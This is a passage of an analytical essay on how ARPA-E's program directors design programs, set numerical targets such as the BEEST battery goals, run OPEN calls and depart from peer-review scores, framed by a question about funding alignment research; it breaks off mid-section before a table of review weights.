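# Program director discretion and active project management at ARPA-E, and whether they suit alignment research

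## ARPA-E and the powers of its program directors

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, pays universities, companies and national laboratories to develop energy technologies that private investors consider too risky. It does no research of its own. Its small staff centers on program directors, who are technical experts serving renewable three-year terms. Each of them designs a program, which at ARPA-E means a time-limited set of projects under one call for proposals. The program director recommends which applicants to fund and manages the projects closely, with the power to rewrite their goals or propose ending them early.

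Most government research funders give their staff much less discretion than ARPA-E does, so ARPA-E is a natural case to study for anyone who wants to fund research in which the best ideas are hard to recognise in advance. Alignment research, in which researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and to check that they do, is one such field, although its progress is harder to measure than the efficiency of a solar panel.

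### From the "Gathering Storm" report to the first awards

In 2005 the National Academies, the private institutions that advise the US government on science, issued *Rising Above the Gathering Storm*, a report on keeping the American economy competitive. Its proposals included an energy agency modelled on the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's funder of speculative technology. According to the National Academies' later review of the agency, *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the proposal called for a very small staff that would turn over every three or four years. The budget was to start at $300 million and reach $1 billion a year within five or six years.

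Congress authorised ARPA-E in the America COMPETES Act of 2007 but gave it no money until 2009, when it received $15 million in regular appropriations and $400 million from that year's economic stimulus. It opened its first call for proposals that May and made its first awards in October.

Earlier attempts to build something like DARPA had poor results. The Department of Energy ran a small office for novel, high-risk energy research from 1977 to 2000. It operated under ordinary civil service rules and, by the mid-1990s, had a budget of $10–11 million a year. The Department of Homeland Security got its own version of DARPA in 2002, but limited it to conventional projects of moderate risk. In 2007 that agency had $38 million, compared with DARPA's $3.1 billion. William Bonvillian, an analyst of innovation policy, told a House subcommittee in April 2007 that the agency had never had the autonomy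 the law provided for. Both offices lacked money as well as independence, so their failures can't show which shortage mattered more.

Congress gave ARPA-E a good deal of independence by statute. The President appoints its director, subject to Senate confirmation, and the director reports directly to the secretary of energy. The agency's budget is separate from the rest of the department's, and Congress doesn't specify how to divide it among technologies. Franklin Orr, a former under secretary of energy, contrasted this with the rest of the department, where Congress and the White House budget office probe "very far down into budget line items."

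### What Congress copied from DARPA

The United States created DARPA in 1958 in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. In 2018 it had about 100 program managers, the equivalent of ARPA-E's program directors, and an annual budget of around $3 billion. According to *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018), both agencies have few layers of management, hire outside the civil service, and employ their technical staff for short fixed terms. Both also let those staff design programs, choose projects and manage them actively, which means changing a project's goals, budget, length or methods while it runs, or stopping it. In 2007 the defence analyst Richard Van Atta described the DARPA program manager to Congress as someone who "conceives and owns the program", subject to approval from two superiors.

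ARPA-E was modeled on DARPA, with some differences. DARPA's technologies have an obvious buyer in the armed forces, but ARPA-E's do not, so ARPA-E added a team of advisers who help projects find a route to market. Unlike DARPA, it also shows applicants the reviewers' comments and lets them reply before it makes a funding decision.

Congress was relying largely on DARPA's reputation when it copied the agency. In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay and colleagues note that outsiders have rarely seen DARPA's internal records. To their knowledge, the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman are the only academic researchers who have had access to its archives. At the time, the only quantitative study of any such agency from internal program data was Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney's study of ARPA-E. Goldstein and Kearney also co-wrote *Funding Breakthrough Research* with Azoulay and one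 other colleague, and all four worked on the 2017 National Academies review, two as committee members and two as consultants. Much of what is known about ARPA-E's methods therefore comes from a small group with unusually good access, and few others have been in a position to check their work.

DARPA gave researchers more freedom in the 1990s than it did under Tony Tether, who became its director in 2001. Tether made heavier use of go/no-go milestones, which are results a project had to achieve by a deadline or face termination. Congress wrote ARPA-E's law while Tether was in charge, and it seems to have had this stricter DARPA in mind. The legislators who settled the final text of the 2007 act wanted ARPA-E's director to "initiate research projects quickly, and just as quickly terminate or restructure projects" that missed their milestones.

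### How ARPA-E departs from peer review

Civilian research agencies usually award grants by peer review. The agency sends each proposal to several outside scientists, who score it against published criteria. In the simplest version, the agency then ranks the proposals by average score and funds them from the top until the money runs out. Staff at some agencies can depart from the ranking, but the scores still largely determine which proposals are funded. Peer review brings in more expertise than any agency could employ, and it makes it hard for an official to steer money towards friends.

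It works less well for proposals that divide the reviewers. Suppose three reviewers each give a mark out of five. A proposal that gets 5, 5 and 1 averages about 3.7 and loses to one that gets three 4s, even if the reviewer who gave the 1 was wrong. An agency that wants a few large successes and can accept many failures may do better to fund the first proposal. Orr, who was an official of the department that houses ARPA-E, expressed a similar opinion when he said that "normal peer review kills many promising ideas."

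ARPA-E also asks outside experts for scores. They first score a concept paper, an outline of five to seven pages, after which the agency encourages or discourages a full application. They then score the full applications. A merit review board considers the scores together with the written comments and the applicants' replies. The board's chair is usually the program director who proposed the program and will run it. The board sends its recommendation to the agency's director, who makes the final decision. Neither the board nor the director has to follow the reviewers' ranking, and program directors have regularly departed from it.

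ARPA-E's program directors recommend projects and the agency's director decides, as the 2017 review and ARPA-E's job advertisement, *Program Director*, explain. Other descriptions give the choice to program directors. Section 16538 of Title 42, the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, makes them responsible for "selecting on the basis of merit each of the projects". A second review, which the National Academies' *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* announced in August 2026, also treats the choice as theirs. Although they don't make the final decision, program directors can put forward a project that reviewers marked down, and they have only one superior to persuade.

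That still gives one person a lot of power. The program director writes the call, usually chairs the board that judges the replies, negotiates the terms of each award and then assesses the work. The checks on that power are mostly internal. Other program directors challenge a proposed program before it goes ahead, and the agency's director approves both the program and the awards. Program directors must also disclose their finances.

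### Legal powers and the cooperative agreement

Under section 16538, a program director judging a proposal's merit must consider its novelty and technical quality, the applicants' ability to carry it out, and whether they have thought about commercial use. The agency's director can add other criteria. The section does not require outside reviewers to rank proposals. However, ARPA-E may fund a project only if the applicant has made a real attempt to find private money or indicates that the project could not survive commercially on its own.

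The hiring powers are just as unusual. Under the U.S. Code, ARPA-E's director can appoint up to 120 scientists, engineers and other professionals "without regard to the civil service laws". Their basic pay can reach Level II of the Executive Schedule, the federal pay scale for top officials, with up to $25,000 a year in extra payments. These powers are meant to help the agency hire quickly and attract people who have good jobs elsewhere. Program directors serve terms of up to three years, which the agency can renew. Turnover brings in new ideas, and the limited term gives program directors a reason to advance projects quickly enough to see results before they leave.

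It is less clear whether the agency still attracts the people its founders had in mind, which matters because it relies so much on individual judgement. The 2026 review by the National Academies found that hiring had shifted towards late-career people and people from national laboratories, and away from those with a purely industrial background. A large majority of program directors had never worked in a startup. The committee recommended that the agency recruit more deliberately across career stages and adopt performance measures that reward taking risks.

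By statute, a program director's responsibilities include recommending changes to a program, or the termination of "research partnerships or whole projects". The 2017 review by the National Academies calls this both an authority and an obligation, so a program director who lets a hopeless project continue is neglecting a duty. The agency's director is responsible for ending programs that aren't achieving their goals.

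The program directors' powers depend partly on what the awards let the agency do. Most ARPA-E awards are cooperative agreements, in which the agency supports somebody else's project and is expected by law to have "substantial involvement" while the work goes on. Federal agencies also commonly pay for outside work through grants and contracts. A grant supports somebody else's project too, but the agency mostly keeps out of the way. With a contract, the government buys something for its own use. ARPA-E may use either of these, as well as cash prizes and more flexible arrangements known in federal law as "other transactions".

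Under its standard terms, ARPA-E can intervene in a project at any time. It helps direct and redirect the technical work, and it can redirect or terminate a project that misses an agreed milestone. The team that receives the award, which ARPA-E calls the performer, normally has to cover at least 20 percent of the project's cost, or 5 percent if it is a university or nonprofit. ARPA-E sets aside the full amount of the award at the start, so a later budget cut by Congress does not by itself halt a project already under way.

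### Size and leadership

In 2016 ARPA-E had 16 program directors, supported by 13 market advisers, a few dozen other staff and some contractors. Its annual budget rose from $280 million in fiscal 2014 to $306 million in fiscal 2017. That was an average of roughly $18 million a year for each program director, compared with about $30 million for each program manager at DARPA. The average award was $2.7 million.

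The budget later grew, though never to the $1 billion of the 2005 proposal. ARPA-E's funding was $460 million in each of fiscal 2024 and 2025, according to the Department of Energy's (2025) budget request for fiscal 2026, which asked for $200 million. Congress had authorised $761 million for fiscal 2025, but an authorisation only sets a ceiling, and the money has to be appropriated separately. *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has tried to abolish the agency or shrink it drastically. By March 2026, ARPA-E had put $4.21 billion into more than 1,700 projects, according to AAU (2026), an association of American research universities.

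ARPA-E's director is Conner Prochaska, whom the Senate confirmed in September 2025, according to the federal technology news site MeriTalk. In April 2026 Prochaska announced $135 million for fusion over 18 months, which ARPA-E (2026) described as its largest fusion investment so far. That is much more than the agency typically spends on a focused program, which is aimed at one technical problem and costs between $10 million and nearly $50 million. ARPA-E is also trying out a quicker way to fund exploratory research outside its established programs, Patel (2026) reports in *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies*.

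### A program director's three years

Applicants for the job of program director must submit a two-page idea for a new program. ARPA-E asks them to frame it around questions credited to George Heilmeier, a former director of DARPA, such as what the limits of current practice are and what "exams" would show success. Those who are hired aren't bound to the idea they pitched. They start by reading, visiting laboratories and companies, and holding a workshop with outside experts; one of the first program directors spent six months canvassing people who worked on the power grid. Then they defend a proposed program in front of their colleagues, and if the agency's director approves it, they issue the call for proposals, run the review and recommend projects. Negotiating the awards takes about another 90 days. After that, they mostly manage the projects through quarterly reports, calls, site visits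 and arguments about milestones, and travel takes up as much as half of their time. A typical technology development project lasts 36 months, the same as a single term, but it can't begin until the program director has spent a good part of that term on design and selection. Someone who leaves after three years will usually hand over unfinished projects to a colleague who did not choose them. Many stay longer, and the agency gives the usual range as three to five years.

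## Designing a program around workshops and numerical targets

New program directors arrive without a program. They typically need at least nine months to start one, according to the National Academies' *Case Studies Used to Assess ARPA-E's Operations*. Azoulay and colleagues put the upper end at 18 months, half of a three-year term. Directors spend much of that time choosing a problem and turning it into a few numerical targets, such as a price per kilowatt-hour, that applicants must show they could reach. These targets affect who applies, and ARPA-E later uses them to judge each project.

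### From the job interview to the published call

The National Academies found in 2017 that nearly every program starts as an idea that a candidate pitched at a job interview. ARPA-E's leaders don't assign subjects, but they can influence them through hiring. For example, they might hire a geologist in the hope of getting a geothermal program. The earliest program directors chose their subjects fairly freely, but ARPA-E hired later ones partly for their expertise in areas it already considered strategic.

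The new program director then begins a "deep dive", months of research into one energy theme. This involves reading and site visits, and can include conferences and commissioned studies. ARPA-E also publishes requests for information, which contain technical questions that anyone can answer. The replies help the agency judge whether a call for proposals would be worthwhile.

The deep dive is meant to find "white space", ARPA-E's term for research that neither companies nor other federal programs are likely to fund. Sometimes the gap is in funding. A technology might attract money for basic science and for late development but none at technology readiness level 3, roughly the stage when researchers first show in an experiment that an idea works. In other cases the gap is technical, and ARPA-E pays people to try to develop a capability that it believes the country needs but that is just beyond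 current technology.

To check that nobody else is filling the gap, program directors ask research managers elsewhere in the Department of Energy what they fund and whether they know of similar work. One program director said that "you know you're on the right track if you get blank stares". A bad idea would also get blank stares, so this test shows little beyond whether the field is empty.

The white space is emptier for some projects than for others. The National Academies' committee examined 63 electricity storage projects that ARPA-E funded up to 2014 and found clear evidence of white space in about half. Significant earlier work existed for 50 of the 63, although the project leader's own institution had done it in half of those cases. This didn't surprise the committee, since a team needs some earlier work to build a prototype.

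The program director then holds a workshop with scientists, engineers and people from industry. They discuss the state of the art, the main obstacles, and which performance targets the field would regard as aggressive but reachable. Some workshops don't lead to a program. Asking participants to help set the targets is risky, because some of them will later apply for the funding and have a reason to prefer targets that suit their own approach. The program director has to know the field well enough to notice when a suggested target favors one applicant's approach.

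After the workshop, a program director who wants to go ahead must answer a list of questions that ARPA-E adapted from Heilmeier's, which also frame the job application. The Learning Agency gives Heilmeier's original eight. Besides the limits of current practice and the "exams" for success, they cover what the researcher is trying to do, what is new about the approach, who cares, the risks, the cost and the time needed. Rohlfing, then ARPA-E's deputy director for technology, presented the agency's version, which runs roughly as follows:

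- What problem would the program solve?
- What is the current state of research, and how would the program break with it?
- What are the program's goals, and how will ARPA-E measure progress towards them?
- Which research communities does the program need to bring together?
- How does it complement the work of other federal programs and of companies?
- Why is now the right time?
- What happens when the program ends, and what might keep the technology off the market?
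- If the program succeeds, how will it advance ARPA-E's mission?

ARPA-E has dropped Heilmeier's separate questions about risk, cost and time, probably because its programs are all risky and have similar budgets and lengths. The questions it added are mostly about other funders and the route to market, since ARPA-E has no guaranteed customer.

The program director next debates the proposal with the other program directors, a step ARPA-E calls "constructive confrontation". Some informal testing usually comes first. *HITEMMP Annual Technical Review* (Kizilyalli, 2022) lists "pre-pitching" before the "extensive internal pitch". The program director revises the proposal in response to the criticism and takes it to the agency's director, who can approve it or ask for more exploration. Only about 15 program directors cover all of energy technology, so few of the critics are likely to be specialists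 in the subject. They are probably better at spotting a vague goal or a weak commercial case than a subtle technical mistake.

If ARPA-E's director approves, the agency publishes the call, with the technical background, the targets and the limits on funding. Only a grants officer may communicate with applicants from then until the agency announces the winners, so program directors have to do most of their persuading beforehand, in the workshop and in the wording of the call.

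### Deriving the BEEST battery targets

Cheeseman's (2022) talk on ARPA-E's battery work included a question the agency's staff like to ask about a technology: "If it works, will it matter?" A program director tries to answer this in advance by setting a numerical target. The director estimates how good or how cheap the technology would have to be before buyers switched to it, then makes that the standard for funding.

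The electric-vehicle program BEEST (Batteries for Electrical Energy Storage in Transportation) is an early example. In its 2010 call, quoted in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024), ARPA-E asked for complete battery systems that stored more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and 300 watt-hours per litre, at $250 per kilowatt-hour or less. Lithium-ion systems typically cost $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour at the time. The agency allotted $35 million to the program and funded ten teams.

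BEEST's program director, David Danielson, later explained in *The BEEST* (2011) that he set the numbers by starting with the gasoline car, which cost its owner about 24 cents a mile, and with the assumption that drivers would worry about running out of charge unless they had a range of at least 250 miles.

The weight target follows from the range. Danielson's figures imply a car that uses a quarter of a kilowatt-hour per mile and has a battery pack of about 300 kilograms. Driving 250 miles therefore takes 62.5 kilowatt-hours, so the pack must hold 208 watt-hours per kilogram, which was about double what existing systems could store.

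For the price, Danielson calculated what an electric car would cost per mile at different battery prices and ranges. Some of the results, in cents per mile, were:

| Battery price per kWh | 100-mile range | 200-mile range | 250-mile range | 300-mile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | 27 | 37 | 42 | 47 |
| $400 | 24 | 30 | 34 | 37 |
| $250 | 21 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| $150 | 19 | 22 | 23 | 24 |

These figures fit a cost of about 17 cents a mile for everything except the battery, plus the price of the battery spread over 150,000 miles. At $600 per kilowatt-hour, a 62.5 kilowatt-hour pack costs $37,500, or 25 cents a mile, which brings the total to 42 cents. At $250, the same pack costs about $15,600 and the total falls to 27 cents.

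A battery could meet the main targets and still be useless, so Danielson added secondary targets. The battery had to last ten years, survive 1,000 charging cycles without losing more than a fifth of its performance, and work from −30 to 65°C. Safety was the only property without a numerical target; the battery had to tolerate abusive charging and physical damage "without catastrophic failure".

The teams tried very different approaches to meeting these targets, from better lithium-ion manufacturing to lithium-air batteries, which were much further from the market but could in principle store far more energy. Danielson put the whole portfolio at $52.8 million and 14 projects, which evidently included some beyond the ten teams funded under the call. One project was a $4.4 million award to Applied Materials, a semiconductor equipment maker, which proposed a battery system at $248 per kilowatt-hour,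 $2 under the limit, when the best comparable system cost $610. Applicants know the limit when they project their costs, so a projection just below it isn't strong evidence that the limit can be met.

### Targets for grid storage, solar panels and geothermal wells

ARPA-E set one dominant target for GRIDS, a 2010 program for storing electricity on the power grid. Weight matters much less in a battery that never moves, so the main target was an investment cost below $100 per kilowatt-hour. ARPA-E funded only applicants who projected that they could reach it. Azoulay and colleagues write that storage this cheap would have transformed the electricity industry, and that companies later used the figure as their own benchmark.

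In MOSAIC, a 2014 solar program, ARPA-E paired a performance target with a cost cap. It wanted panels that concentrate sunlight onto very small cells and turn more than 30 percent of it into electricity, to help improve on conventional flat panels by half. Panels mounted on a separate sun-tracking device had to cost less than $125 per square metre to produce, while those with built-in tracking could cost up to $150. ARPA-E also required the panels to be less than 2.5 centimetres thick and to lose less than 1 percent of their performance a year.

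Efficiency and cost per square metre are not much use as separate targets, because a team could make a very efficient panel out of unaffordable materials, or a cheap panel that produced hardly any power. Together they set an approximate price for power. In sunlight of 1,000 watts per square metre, a panel that just met both main targets would produce 300 watts for $125, or about 42 cents a watt.

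The agency still designs programs this way. In January 2025 it issued a call for technology to draw power from rock far hotter than today's engineered geothermal systems can use. Drillers have sunk about 20 wells into such rock, most of which failed quickly, and none of them now produces power. The call, ARPA-E's *Stimulate Utilization of Plentiful Energy in Rocks Through High-Temperature Original Technologies (SUPERHOT)* (2026), gives a reason for each target:

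- The reservoir must be at 375 to 500°C and above 22 megapascals. Pure water becomes supercritical at about 375°C and 22 megapascals, and hotter wells yield more power.
- Each well or pair of wells must produce more than 25 megawatts, compared with about 10 megawatts per site at the current limit of around 220°C.
- The well must last more than 15 years.
- Construction must cost less than $3,000 per kilowatt, which is below the cost of conventional engineered geothermal systems.
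- The electricity must cost $30 per megawatt-hour, to compete with other power sources that run around the clock.

ARPA-E says the cost estimates are mainly meant to stop teams from choosing materials that would survive the heat but cost too much to use. The 15-year lifetime is harder to check because projects last only three years, so applicants have to supply a method for estimating it. Suitable test facilities either don't exist or aren't readily available, so the agency planned to fund one or two projects to provide them for the other teams. The funding comes from about $30 million that SUPERHOT shares with a companion call.

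### How targets go wrong

The BEEST price target was too easy by Danielson's own calculation. At $250 per kilowatt-hour, a car with a 250-mile range would cost 27 cents a mile, compared with 24 cents for gasoline. Matching gasoline at that range required a battery price of about $170. A $250 battery could compete in a car with a shorter range, but drivers would then worry about running out of charge, which the program was meant to prevent. ARPA-E set a stricter limit of $125 for RANGE, its next electric-vehicle battery program, launched in 2013.

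A program director can also choose the wrong thing to measure. Battery researchers had often focused on the energy stored in a single cell, but a car needs a complete pack with casing, cooling and protection. Danielson avoided that mistake by setting BEEST's main targets for the complete system. In RANGE, the agency went further and considered the whole vehicle. ITIF, a Washington think tank, welcomed this change in *ARPA-E's RANGE Program Will Boost Battery Innovation* (2013) as a departure from earlier government efforts.

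The reason was partly safety, because a battery that stores more energy also releases more when crushed, and the extra shielding can cancel out the weight saved. For RANGE, ARPA-E therefore lowered the energy target to 150 watt-hours per kilogram and required that batteries not overheat uncontrollably when crushed. According to Electronic Design's *Research Sponsored by ARPA-E Seeks Next-Generation EV Power Technology*, it also looked for batteries that could double as part of the car's frame or crumple zone. Such a battery could be heavier and still reduce the car's total weight.

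Even range may have been the wrong target. Cheeseman compared two imaginary electric cars on an 860-mile drive from Orlando to Washington. One could go 200 miles and recharge in 15 minutes, while the other could go 400 miles but took an hour to recharge. They arrived within about 15 minutes of each other, although the long-range car needed a battery twice as large and cost $40,000 instead of $30,000. None of the targets Danielson listed for BEEST covered charging time.

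The market can also overtake a target that was reasonable when the program director set it. Figures from other parts of the Department of Energy that worked on car batteries give an idea of how quickly costs fell. *Overview of the DOE VTO Advanced Battery R&D Program* (Howell, Cunningham and colleagues, 2016) gave a goal of $125 per kilowatt-hour by 2020, described as a 75 percent cut from 2012, which implies a starting point of about $500. *Overview of the DOE Advanced Battery R&D Program* (Faguy, 2015) reported a projected cost of $289 for advanced plug-in hybrid batteries. By December 2022 Cheeseman was assuming a price of $150. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, since some are projected production costs and the last is a round figure for an illustration, but the downward trend is clear. Sometime before the end of 2022, ordinary car batteries became cheaper than BEEST's ambitious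 target for new ones.

This matters because new battery technology is slow to reach buyers. The National Academies' committee estimated that a new concept takes seven to ten years to mature. A battery conceived in 2010 would therefore have reached the market between 2017 and 2020 and had to compete with the lithium-ion batteries of those years. Even a target of a third of today's price can be too weak if the existing product is improving quickly. Funding delays make the problem worse. ARPA-E expected to make the SUPERHOT awards in July 2026, 18 months after it issued the call.

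The GRIDS target of $100 stayed ambitious for longer. Cheeseman's figure of $150 for a car battery, 12 years later, was still well above it, and the GRIDS target was for the investment cost of grid storage. In 2017 a trade publication reported that Eos Energy Storage had cut the cost of its battery systems to below $100, but one company's announcement doesn't establish what buyers generally paid. The Department of Energy later set a goal of less than $100 for car batteries too, and ultimately $80.

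In Danielson's table, a car with a 250-mile range and a battery priced at $150 per kilowatt-hour costs 23 cents a mile, slightly less than the gasoline benchmark. The outcome BEEST was meant to produce had therefore more or less arrived by 2022, at least on cost. This evidence doesn't justify giving ARPA-E much of the credit. Howell and colleagues reported that world production of electric vehicle batteries had doubled every year since 2010, and larger factories usually make products cheaper. By the end of 2015, only four companies from ARPA-E's 63 storage projects had a product on the market, and the National Academies' committee couldn't be sure that all four products came from work ARPA-E funded.

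## Focused programs and open calls for ideas

BEEST funded only car batteries. An inventor with a better way to drill geothermal wells could not apply, and neither could a battery chemist who had an idea a year after the call closed. To catch ideas like these, ARPA-E also runs OPEN solicitations, which periodically accept proposals from any area of energy technology. According to the National Academies, the OPEN calls of 2009, 2012 and 2015 accounted for about a third of the agency's funding.

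### Why ARPA-E uses both

ARPA-E's first staff decided on this mixture. They expected most projects to come from focused programs, but wanted an occasional open call to bring in ideas they had not thought of, and hoped some of those ideas would inspire new programs. The first call, in May 2009, probably had to be open anyway. The agency was still hiring its first staff and had no confirmed director, so it had not had time to design a focused program.

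Focused programs leave many topics uncovered. By October 2016 ARPA-E had launched 38 of them, or about five a year. If nobody on the staff was interested in, say, the steel inside power transformers, no focused program would fund work on it, however good the proposals were.

Still, a focused program has advantages over an open call. Its teams all work on the same problem, so ARPA-E brings them together at a kickoff meeting and once a year to report their progress. A program director who learns something from one project can use it to revise the milestones of another. The agency can also pay for tools that several teams need. ARPA-E's report to Congress on fiscal 2022 (ARPA-E, 2024) describes two projects, together worth $5 million, to develop better ways of measuring the environmental impact of building materials. One purpose was to help the teams in HESTIA, a focused program for buildings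 that store carbon. The teams in an OPEN round work on such different things that they have much less to offer each other.

It is hard to tell whether OPEN projects have inspired focused programs. The National Academies' account of the OPEN calls mentions the hope that they would, but names no program that began this way. Program directors may also get ideas from applications they reject, and that influence would be even harder to trace.

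### The odds and the cost of applying

The 2009 call drew about 3,700 concept papers. ARPA-E encouraged 334 full applications, about 9 percent of that number. It sent them to two sets of outside panels and chose 37 projects, which was 11 percent of the full applications and about 1 percent of the concept papers.

The odds later improved, but OPEN calls remained much harder to win than focused programs. In the ARPA-E records for 2009–2015 that the National Academies analysed, about 2 percent of concept papers in OPEN calls led to award negotiations. The average for focused programs was about 11 percent, and some reached around 30 percent. The records omit concept papers from the 2009 call, which would lower the OPEN figure. The rate across both kinds of call was 5 percent, which implies that roughly two-thirds of all concept papers went to OPEN calls, where they competed for a third of the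 money.

This doesn't mean that ARPA-E held OPEN applicants to a higher standard. Many researchers don't apply to focused calls because they can see that they have no chance of meeting the targets, while almost nobody has a reason not to apply to an OPEN call.

Most of this work falls on the applicants. ARPA-E adopted concept papers, which were rare in the Department of Energy at the time, to save people from writing full applications that had little chance. The total effort was probably still large. If a concept paper took one person a week and a full application took a month, applicants to the 2009 call spent about 100 years of work in total, or nearly three years for each project that ARPA-E chose. These durations are guesses, but they illustrate that concept papers can make up most of the work because there are so many of them. Shortening them can therefore save applicants a lot of time.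 For the most recent round, ARPA-E's *Vision OPEN 2024* (2024) set a limit of four pages, down from the earlier five to seven.

ARPA-E gives some unsuccessful applicants a place in the technology showcase at its annual summit, which typically attracts about 2,000 people, including investors and other government funders.

### Choosing between proposals that have little in common

The program director of a focused program can hold every proposal to the same figure, such as the GRIDS limit of $100 per kilowatt-hour. Proposals to an OPEN call have no shared numerical target, and several program directors judge them because no one person knows enough about all of energy technology. In the 2024 OPEN round, ARPA-E asked each applicant to name at least one technical category "for review purposes".

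The 2017 review states that OPEN calls, like focused ones, list technical categories with performance targets, but its only example comes from MOSAIC, the focused solar program. Separate targets for each category also wouldn't help anyone choose between proposals in different categories.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's awards from the 2024 round show how hard it is to compare projects. One is for a new steel that the lab's researchers believe could cut the energy lost in power transformers by more than 20 percent. Another is for a way of making high-purity graphite in three to six hours instead of one or two days. A third is for a new design for the "blanket" around a fusion chamber, which absorbs heat and produces fuel for the reaction, in power plants that don't yet exist. These benefits have no common unit, so the people choosing have to weigh how much each project would matter if it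 worked, how likely it is to work, and whether somebody else would pay for it.

Program directors will answer those questions differently, partly because each knows some fields better than others. One who favors the fusion project has to win over colleagues who would rather fund steel. An OPEN call therefore probably gives each program director less freedom than a focused program does, even though it leaves more to the judgement of the group. It also makes it harder to hold any one person responsible for a poor choice. There is little evidence on how the group settles its disagreements, and the main study of ARPA-E's selections leaves out OPEN calls.

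Without a shared target, it is also harder to judge later whether a project succeeded. In the 2024 round, applicants with a new source of energy could propose their own criteria for success, provided they could relate them to the goal of net-zero emissions by 2050 and to a plausible route to a competitive price. Applicants have an obvious incentive to choose criteria they expect to meet. In a focused program, much of what counts as success is set in the call, but in an OPEN round the program director has to settle it for each project when negotiating milestones.

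### DARPA's standing announcements

At DARPA, each technical office keeps an announcement permanently open, so its program managers can fund a good idea whenever it arrives, even if it fits none of their current programs. ARPA-E's OPEN calls come only every three years and accept submissions for about 90 to 120 days, according to the 2017 review. Someone who had an idea at a random time would have roughly a one-in-nine chance of finding a 120-day window open. Otherwise they would wait about 16 months on average, and possibly well over two years. A small company might not survive that long, and a researcher might well have moved on.

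The National Academies' committee thought ARPA-E probably could not copy DARPA's system without a larger and more secure budget. DARPA had far more money and did not face yearly threats to eliminate its budget. Because ARPA-E funds each project in full at the start, a large standing call would force it to hold back money for proposals that might never arrive, without knowing whether it would get new money the next year.

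The two agencies' review methods probably matter as well. DARPA doesn't use outside peer review, so its staff can consider a single proposal as soon as it comes in. ARPA-E does use outside reviewers, and convening a panel is much more practical for 300 applications than for one.

A fixed window lets the agency compare applications and take the best, whereas staff running a standing call have to decide whether each proposal is good enough without knowing what will arrive next month. The fixed window's advantage is smaller when the applications cover fields as different as steel and fusion.

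### OPEN rounds since 2015

ARPA-E has kept to the three-year cycle, with further rounds in 2018, 2021 and 2024. The National Academies and ARPA-E give these figures for four of the six:

| Round | Projects | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 41 | $175.0 million |
| 2012 | 67 | $158.7 million |
| 2015 | 38 | $125.0 million |
| 2021 | 68 | $175.0 million |

The 2009 total is higher than the 37 projects ARPA-E first chose. It may include some of the six projects that the agency funded in October 2010 outside any particular call. *Who Wins ARPA-E Grants?*, by the venture capitalist Nordan (2012), counts those six together with the OPEN awards. By that count, these early awards averaged $3.7 million, more than the average in any focused program at the time. But the average in the 2012 round was about $2.4 million, slightly below the average for the whole agency. For 2018, only a combined figure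 is available. The trade publication WorkBoat reported that the first four rounds provided over $600 million to 225 projects, which would leave roughly 80 projects for that year.

An OPEN round takes up much of the agency's money in the year it falls. In fiscal 2022, ARPA-E chose 135 projects at a total cost of $309.1 million, and more than half of that money went to the 2021 OPEN round.

The 2024 round, for which ARPA-E planned to spend about $150 million, was only partly open. Each proposal had to fit a single subtopic under one of three goals: abundant energy without greenhouse gas emissions, a network for moving energy around the country in several forms, or sustainable uses of carbon in materials. Under the first goal, ARPA-E ruled out technologies that depended on capturing carbon or on using energy more efficiently. A design for a much better air conditioner would have struggled to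 fit anywhere, though ARPA-E had once funded a whole program to find one. But one subtopic was for "fundamentally new forms of primary energy" that nobody had explored. Set goals may reduce the number of hopeless applications and make the rest easier to compare, but they bring back some of the blind spots that OPEN calls are meant to remove.

The process was also slow. ARPA-E issued the call in May 2024, gave applicants eight weeks to submit concept papers, and expected to announce its choices in April 2025, 11 months after the call.

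### Smaller calls between the rounds

Since 2019 ARPA-E has also issued Exploratory Topics, small calls that it can add at any time to a solicitation that stays open. They fund early tests of an idea, teams that support a focused program, and work in areas where the agency might later start one. In fiscal 2022 the agency chose 26 projects under three of these topics, for a total of $24.1 million.

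Exploratory Topics are quicker than an OPEN round. In February 2022 ARPA-E issued one for small businesses with unusual energy ideas and chose 20 projects five months later. They also let the agency look into subjects that would be hard to defend as a full program. In September 2022 it offered up to $10 million for research on low-energy nuclear reactions, better known as cold fusion, which most physicists regard as discredited. It chose eight projects the following February. But ARPA-E usually picks the topic, so an Exploratory Topic is closer to a small focused program than to an open call. Someone with an idea that nobody at the agency expected usually still has to wait for an OPEN round.

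ARPA-E's nearest equivalent to DARPA's standing announcements is SPARKS, a call that accepts applications until September 30, 2029. It is for ideas that fall outside the focused programs or emerge after those programs have closed. According to a summary by the New Jersey Institute of Technology, the awards can pay for a first test of a concept or for studies that help ARPA-E design a later focused program. Applicants can't use SPARKS for ideas that an open focused call already covers.

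SPARKS is very small, however. Granted AI's grants database entry, *Spurring Projects to Advance Energy Research and Knowledge Swiftly (SPARKS)*, lists $10 million in total and a maximum of $500,000 per award. That is enough for 20 awards of the largest size, and about 2 percent of ARPA-E's budget for fiscal 2025 alone. The agency has since added other routes, including the FASTER scheme for exploratory research and a 2026 call for new innovators, *Inspiring Generations of New Innovators to Impact Technologies in Energy 2026*.

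An inventor who needs several million dollars for a prototype, in a field without a focused program, will probably have to wait for the next OPEN round. On the usual cycle, that would come in 2027, if the agency can afford it. A round as large as the one in 2024 would have used three-quarters of the $200 million that the Department of Energy requested for ARPA-E in fiscal 2026.

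## Choosing proposals that reviewers scored lower

In a focused program, unlike an OPEN round, one program director has the most say over what gets funded. Program directors often departed from outside reviewers' scores between 2009 and 2015, when roughly half of the projects chosen for focused programs would have missed out on funding if ARPA-E had simply picked the highest-scoring proposals.

### Two rounds of review

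Outside experts give equal weight to the technology's likely impact and its scientific and technical merit when they score a concept paper. An idea scores well on impact if it could displace existing technology instead of slightly improving it, and if the applicant understands the competition. Merit includes the soundness of the approach and the abilities of the team.

The program director uses the scores and comments to draw up a list of applicants to encourage. The merit review board finalises the list, and the agency's director approves it. ARPA-E encouraged 19 percent of the concept papers in the records that the National Academies analysed.

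A new set of reviewers then scores each full application from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The National Academies give these weights:

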